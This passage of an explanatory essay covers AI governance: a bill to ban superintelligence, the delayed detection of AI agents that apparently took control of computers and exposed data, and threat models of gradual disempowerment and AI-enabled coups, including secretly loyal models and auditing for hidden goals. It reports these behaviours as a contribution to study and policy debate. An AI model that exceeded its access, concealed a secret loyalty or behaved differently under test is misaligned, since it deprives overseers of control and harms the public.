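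Much would depend on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A strict official might apply the first part to models already on sale. The second part is narrower, but someone would have to judge, before any attempt, whether a system could overthrow a government.

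The bill does have one advantage over rules that apply when a company releases a model, since its new department would monitor advanced systems throughout their development. In June Trump signed an order letting developers voluntarily show the government their models before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. OpenAI never planned to release the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so a check before release would have missed it.

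The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again. The new Democratic majorities might be more receptive, but Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

### What governments could see and stop

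Humans could still halt every system involved. OpenAI and Hugging Face kept formal authority over their computers, although the agents actually controlled some of them for a few days. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they could stop the tests because the agents depended on computers that the company controlled. This would have been harder if the agents had copied themselves elsewhere, as Sable does. Stopping the tests could not make the copied data secret again.

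The delay in detecting the agents was much more worrying than the difficulty of stopping them. Eight days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's security alert, and almost eight weeks between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's first record of it. The agents left conspicuous evidence, including an outage and tens of thousands of messages on a company server, but a more careful system could do as much damage and leave less evidence. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last one.

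Governments were in a weaker position than the companies because they relied on the companies to tell them about breaches. When Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive in early September, the company had known about the Medicare breach for weeks, but the government formally learned of it only a week after the meeting. Elected officials had the legal power to protect their own website but didn't know they needed to use it. The public record may also understate the problem, since it consists largely of incidents that companies found in their own files and chose to disclose.

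OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and took no payment, although they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. Both would have helped them judge how well the company had supervised its agents. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what they published. They report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from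 inviting investigators.

METR wants independent investigators to have deep access after serious incidents, so that they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's remedy would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry might take weeks or months. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong went further, proposing that the law force companies to accept such investigations after severe enough incidents. His model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Its investigators can take the flight recorders and question the crew without the airline's invitation, and the airline cannot choose which part of the flight they examine.

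## How political control could fail without an AI revolt

Having an outside investigator report what an AI system had done, or a regulator order the company to stop, would not help the public much if the government no longer had a reason to care what the public wanted. Governments listen to people partly because of elections and courts, but also because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Two works published in 2025 argue that AI could end that dependence. One describes an unplanned decline in the public's influence, and the other describes a leader who seizes power using machines that obey him completely.

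### Why governments bargain with their people

Wars have often led countries to extend the vote. Britain gave it to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting many who had not had it. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when it was drafting men who were too young to vote.

Taxpayers have a similar hold over governments. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from people's wages and spending. Protesters demand reforms that would cost it $10 billion a year, and they threaten a strike that would cut the revenue from people by a quarter. The strike would cost the government $20 billion, so it does better to give in. If AI companies paid $90 billion and people only $10 billion, the same strike would cost $2.5 billion, and the government would do better to refuse the reforms even if just as many people joined.

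Pensioners show that people can keep their rights after they stop being useful to the state. They do little paid work and no fighting, yet most democracies treat them well because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live in states that younger people staff and defend, and those younger people expect to grow old. No country has yet found out whether elections would still constrain a government that needed almost nobody to work or fight for it.

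### A decline that nobody plans

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the view that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought. For example, a ministry struggles to carry out a policy that its own staff consider monstrous. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much this dependence on humans matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

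The competition that could push companies to hand their management to AI would also push them to replace their staff with it. As wages shrink, people account for a smaller share of spending. Suppose the share of a country's output bought by households falls from 70 per cent to 10 per cent as AI-run firms buy more from each other. Builders who used to make flats will then switch to data centres because they earn more that way, even though nobody has decided that flats are unimportant.

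Culture has also depended on people to pass it on. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members had to be celibate, numbered several thousand in the 1840s and have only a handful of members today. Once AI systems write and select much of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who believed it. Competition would make this worse, because a company whose chatbot kept lonely users talking all night might earn more than one whose chatbot encouraged them to sleep.

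The state would need fewer taxpayers, clerks and police officers, and it could watch and persuade its citizens more cheaply. Ministers who deferred to AI advice would also understand less of what they signed.

Today, each system helps to correct the others. If factories poison a river, journalists report it and voters demand a law. That becomes less likely if the factories' owners pay most of the taxes and an AI system built to hold people's attention chooses the news. Kulveit and colleagues add that a repair in one system makes people rely more on another. For example, a parliament could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would no longer depend on employers, but they would depend entirely on the state, so it would matter even more that the state answered to them.

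In this argument, political control could fail without any AI having a legal right, a weapon or even a desire to rule. Companies still hold the contracts and ministers still sign the laws, so formal authority stays where it was. Actual control is harder to locate because everyone is responding to competitors. A government could reverse any single step, but a country that did so alone might fall behind its rivals. Each step would also leave the public with less power to make the government try.

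Kulveit and colleagues fear that people might eventually be unable to get even what they need to survive. This is the most speculative part of their argument, because a state that can ignore its people may still provide for them.

### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with that of countries whose governments are funded mainly by oil. Political scientists call these rentier states because their income is more like a landlord's rent than a tax people have agreed to pay. Kuwait gets about nine-tenths of its government revenue from oil. Its citizens pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. They also had the most outspoken elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024. The emir then dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, while Kuwaitis continued to receive their salaries.

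Norway shows that oil need not have this effect. It was an established democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. Its parliament decides how much of the oil money the government may spend, and Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages. Whether democracy or oil comes first seems to matter, which is encouraging for countries that already have strong parliaments and courts.

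But oil replaced only part of what Norway's government needed from its people. The government still had to recruit teachers, soldiers and engineers, including those who extracted the oil. Kuwait is a closer comparison to AI because foreigners, who cannot vote, make up about two-thirds of its population and do most of the work in private companies. AI workers would resemble Kuwait's foreign workforce as well as its oil.

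### Living on dividends

One reply is that people who own things do not have to be useful. Retired people with savings live comfortably without working, and a society could do the same by renting out its land and collecting dividends from AI-run firms. This fits Matthew Barnett's view that a lawful and peaceful takeover might not be very bad.

The reply is partly right, as a simple example shows. Suppose people own 90 per cent of a country's wealth and AI systems own 10 per cent. After living expenses, people's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 10 per cent. The AI systems will own half of everything after about 33 years. After a century, people will own little more than 1 per cent, but they will be 19 times as rich as they were at the start.

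Being 19 times as rich would benefit people greatly if they mainly wanted things that machines can make. It would help less with beachfront land, for which AI systems could outbid them, or with political influence, which depends on having as much to spend as the other side. People could slow their relative decline by buying shares in the fastest-growing firms, if those firms would sell them.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that property would protect people for long, because ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A share is worth nothing if no court will order the company to pay the dividend, or if the legislature taxes the dividend away. In 1972 Idi Amin, Uganda's military ruler, expelled most of the country's Asian minority, who owned much of its trade and industry, and gave their businesses to his supporters. Uganda's economy suffered badly, and many of the owners got their property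 back only in the 1990s, under a different government. If a future government took the property of shareholders who did no work, its economy would not suffer that damage, although Assadi would expect other owners to fear for their own property.

The reply also offers little to people who own almost nothing. The poorer half of American households holds about 2.5 per cent of household wealth. Those households would need a government to give them shares or an income, and they would have more power to demand this while the government still needed their work.

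### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He points out that the feedback in them only ever reinforces the danger. But real people act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. People who expected AI to make them powerless might likewise strike, vote for bans or attack data centres long before it could do so. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity", and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause one.

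This year's bill to ban superintelligence gives him some support, and he is surely right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But resistance can fail. When English textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their wages, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the owners kept their machines. Resistance to AI would have the best chance while factories and armies still depended on people who might join it. It could also backfire by giving a frightened government an excuse for emergency powers.

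### A coup that officials refused to serve

In March 1920 about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin, the elected government fled, and a nationalist official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. He occupied the ministries, but senior civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank would not release money on his signature. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off gas and electricity. Kapp gave up within five days.

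Refusal had not always helped the government. When it asked the army to put down the revolt, leading generals would not let their troops fire on fellow soldiers. Clerks, bankers and railway workers defeated Kapp by refusing to cooperate, and an AI workforce loyal to him could have done all their jobs.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. It focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts in skills such as military planning, hacking and persuasion, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It identifies three developments that would make a coup easier.

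**AI that is openly loyal to a leader.** A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to want military robots that obey him. Davidson and colleagues imagine a government buying such robots in a hurry during a crisis, with developers training them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Nobody would notice the problem until he gave an illegal order. He would not need a fully automated army to stage a coup. In 1967, 60 soldiers were able to overthrow the president of Dahomey, now Benin, because nobody stopped them.

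The head of an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would make its successors loyal to him too, until one of them was running the army's drones. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, developers could train a model to deceive its users, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover.

Once AI can do all AI research, a company's small lead over its rivals could become a large one. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software would advance as much in the next four months as it recently had in three years. A four-month lead would then equal three years of progress at the earlier pace, and a few executives might be the only people who could use the company's best model or who knew how good it was. Outsiders already know little about unreleased models such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

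These developments reinforce one another, since a chief executive with the best AI researchers could give an AI a secret loyalty that outsiders lacked the skill to detect. Making AI more obedient would not help, because a plotter needs obedient AI. A plotter who overestimated the AI's obedience might seize power and then lose it to the AI.

Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would attempt this, and no existing army could run without soldiers. Human refusal is a less reliable safeguard than Kapp's failure suggests. Davidson and colleagues note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in each, enough soldiers took part or stood aside.

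### How democracies have ended

Many of those coups replaced one dictator with another. In *How Democracies Fall Apart* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted only the collapse of democracies. Coups caused 64 per cent of these collapses between 1946 and 1999. Between 2000 and 2010, leaders who took power lawfully and then dismantled the limits on it caused 40 per cent, about the same share as coups.

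In *A Third Wave of Autocratization Is Here* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg used a broader measure that included any substantial decline in democracy, even if the democracy survived. In the wave that began in about 1994, roughly 70 per cent of the declines were gradual erosion under leaders who had gained office legally. The two results are not directly comparable, because some of the countries in the second count remained democracies. Coups still happen, as they have recently in Mali, Myanmar and Niger, but a safeguard that only prevented coups would miss a large share of the danger.

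AI could also help a leader who prefers legal methods. Governments have many powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax authority that can carry out 500 full audits a year cannot audit many of the president's critics. With AI it might audit 50,000 companies, find a mistake in most of them, and prosecute only those whose owners had given money to the opposition. Each prosecution might look proper by itself. If human inspectors did this work, they would probably notice the pattern, and one of them might tell a journalist.

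### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI is going to replace people who can refuse orders, developers could try to build AI that refuses some orders too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that obey the law even when their owner tells them to break it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a government should verify that an agent does this before entrusting it with public power.

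O'Keefe and colleagues would let the law impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Such an agent would have limited legal standing, with duties but no general right to own property or vote. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain, where a dead person's estate, for example, can owe tax before any heir has accepted it. She is more worried about the technology, because an agent might learn to look law-abiding in tests and behave differently afterwards.

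*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider field of research. One aim is to build systems that follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same job, whether or not those rules apply to AI. For example, a system that sold insurance would not lie about the policy. Kolt and colleagues prefer law to a company's own list of principles because law in a democracy comes from a public process that citizens can influence. They call obedience to law a "lower bound", meaning that a safe system would also need other restraints.

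Law-following robots would have been useless to Kapp, who had no legal claim to be chancellor. They might even have been better than human soldiers at refusing illegal orders, which soldiers often obey for fear of being shot. However, an argument that persuaded one robot would probably persuade every robot running the same software. Davidson and colleagues warn that a plotter could use his own AI to search for such an argument, perhaps a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Robots that followed the purpose of a law would be harder to trick this way than robots that followed its exact words, but they would need more freedom to judge what the purpose was. An army might reasonably fear that they would misjudge it in battle.

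The plotter could also lie to the robots about the facts. An order to arrest a minister is legal if a judge has issued a warrant, and a robot might be able to check for one only in a database that the plotter controls. Current agents can be careless about permission, as the "GO" message in the Hugging Face attack showed. O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step.

### When the leader can change the law

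On 1 May 2021 the party of El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, used its new two-thirds majority in the legislature to dismiss the judges of the constitutional court. The judges ruled the same night that their dismissal was unconstitutional. The legislature appointed replacements anyway, and the police escorted them into the building. That September the new judges allowed the president to run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had seemed to forbid. He won easily in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature abolished term limits.

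The constitution let a two-thirds majority of the legislature remove judges for reasons set out in law, but the judges said the constitution had not been followed. If the police that night had been law-following robots, they would have kept the replacement judges out if they treated the court as the final authority, and let them in if they treated the legislature as the final authority. Whoever wrote their instructions, possibly years earlier, would have decided the outcome. By September the robots would no longer have faced this conflict, because the only court still sitting agreed with the president.

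An instruction to follow the law would therefore stop a leader who gave plainly illegal orders, and it would force other leaders to change the law first. That takes time and happens in public, so opponents get a warning and perhaps an election. But the instruction would not protect people from a leader who already had the support of the legislature and the courts. Bukele was also extremely popular, and many Salvadorans thought they were getting what they had voted for.

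Engineers could build robots that obeyed the law as of a certain date and ignored later changes. This would block the Salvadoran route, but it would also stop people from correcting bad laws. Robots fixed to American law as of late 1850, for example, would have kept returning people who had escaped from slavery.

A better rule would delay only the changes that entrench a leader, such as longer terms or the removal of judges. Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Robots could wait for the second vote before acting on such a change. A leader might still replace the robots, but he would have to do it before an election he could lose.

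Some laws deserve disobedience from the start. On 9 November 1989, crowds gathered at a crossing in the Berlin Wall after a confused announcement about new travel rules. The officer in charge, Harald Jäger, could not get clear instructions from his superiors and eventually opened the gate without their permission. A machine that strictly followed East German law would have kept it closed. Kolt and colleagues' case for law rests on legitimate institutions, so it does not support perfect enforcement of a dictator's rules. But an AI that disobeyed any law it thought unjust would be choosing which laws people lived under, and few people would want that either.

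### Shared access and outside audit

Davidson and colleagues also recommend safeguards that do not rely on the AI's own judgement. They say that no individual should be able to command enough military AI for a coup, and that the army should buy its systems from several independent developers. As with AI advisers, using several suppliers would add little protection if they all relied on the same company's AI, because one hidden loyalty could then end up in every robot.

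Auditors with enough access could look for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. A government that let its auditors only question a military AI would therefore learn little. The auditors would also need tools about as good as the developer's, which would be hard to get if one company were far ahead of everyone else.

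Audits don't help when an AI's loyalty is already open. For that case, Davidson and colleagues want to give other people access to the same capabilities. If only the president's office had an AI that could find every gap in the constitution, the opposition might not learn of a gap until the president used it. Courts, legislators and rival parties with access to the same AI could find the gap first and close it. Sharing an AI that designs weapons would be reckless, so Davidson and colleagues would limit the use of such systems and have several public bodies supervise them.

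They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they argue that he would lose allies by doing so, since other powerful people would lose access and influence. A government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself, although it can threaten to take its business elsewhere. They also suspect that many coups depend on opportunity. A president who would never spend five years dismantling safeguards might still be tempted to seize power if his advisers told him that the army's robots would do whatever he said.

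### To whom the controllers answer

Many proposals for controlling AI would give a government more power over it, which the government could use to prevent dangerous development or to suppress its opponents. The department that Sanders and Casar propose might stop a company from building a dangerous system. But under a president who no longer answered to voters or courts, it could stop his opponents from using AI while his own systems kept running. Davidson and colleagues accept that putting all advanced AI in a single national project could improve security and reduce reckless competition, but it would also give whoever ran the project a better chance of taking over the country.

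Governments could reduce this danger by making a powerful AI easier to stop than to use. A court, a legislative committee or a regulator might each be able to suspend a military system for 48 hours, while any use of it inside the country would need the approval of all three. But a plotter inside the regulator could then switch off the robots that were defending the parliament. The German government faced a similar problem in 1920, when its generals refused to send the soldiers it needed. A suspension should therefore end automatically unless a court renews it.

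Countries can also keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about replacing the staff of bodies that exist to restrain a leader, such as electoral commissions. AI might count votes faster, but that would add little in a country that already gets its results overnight. The same goes for the officers who authorise force against civilians and the officials who carry out court judgments. These jobs are a small part of any economy, so keeping people in them would cost little, and anyone attempting a coup like Kapp's would still have to persuade those people.
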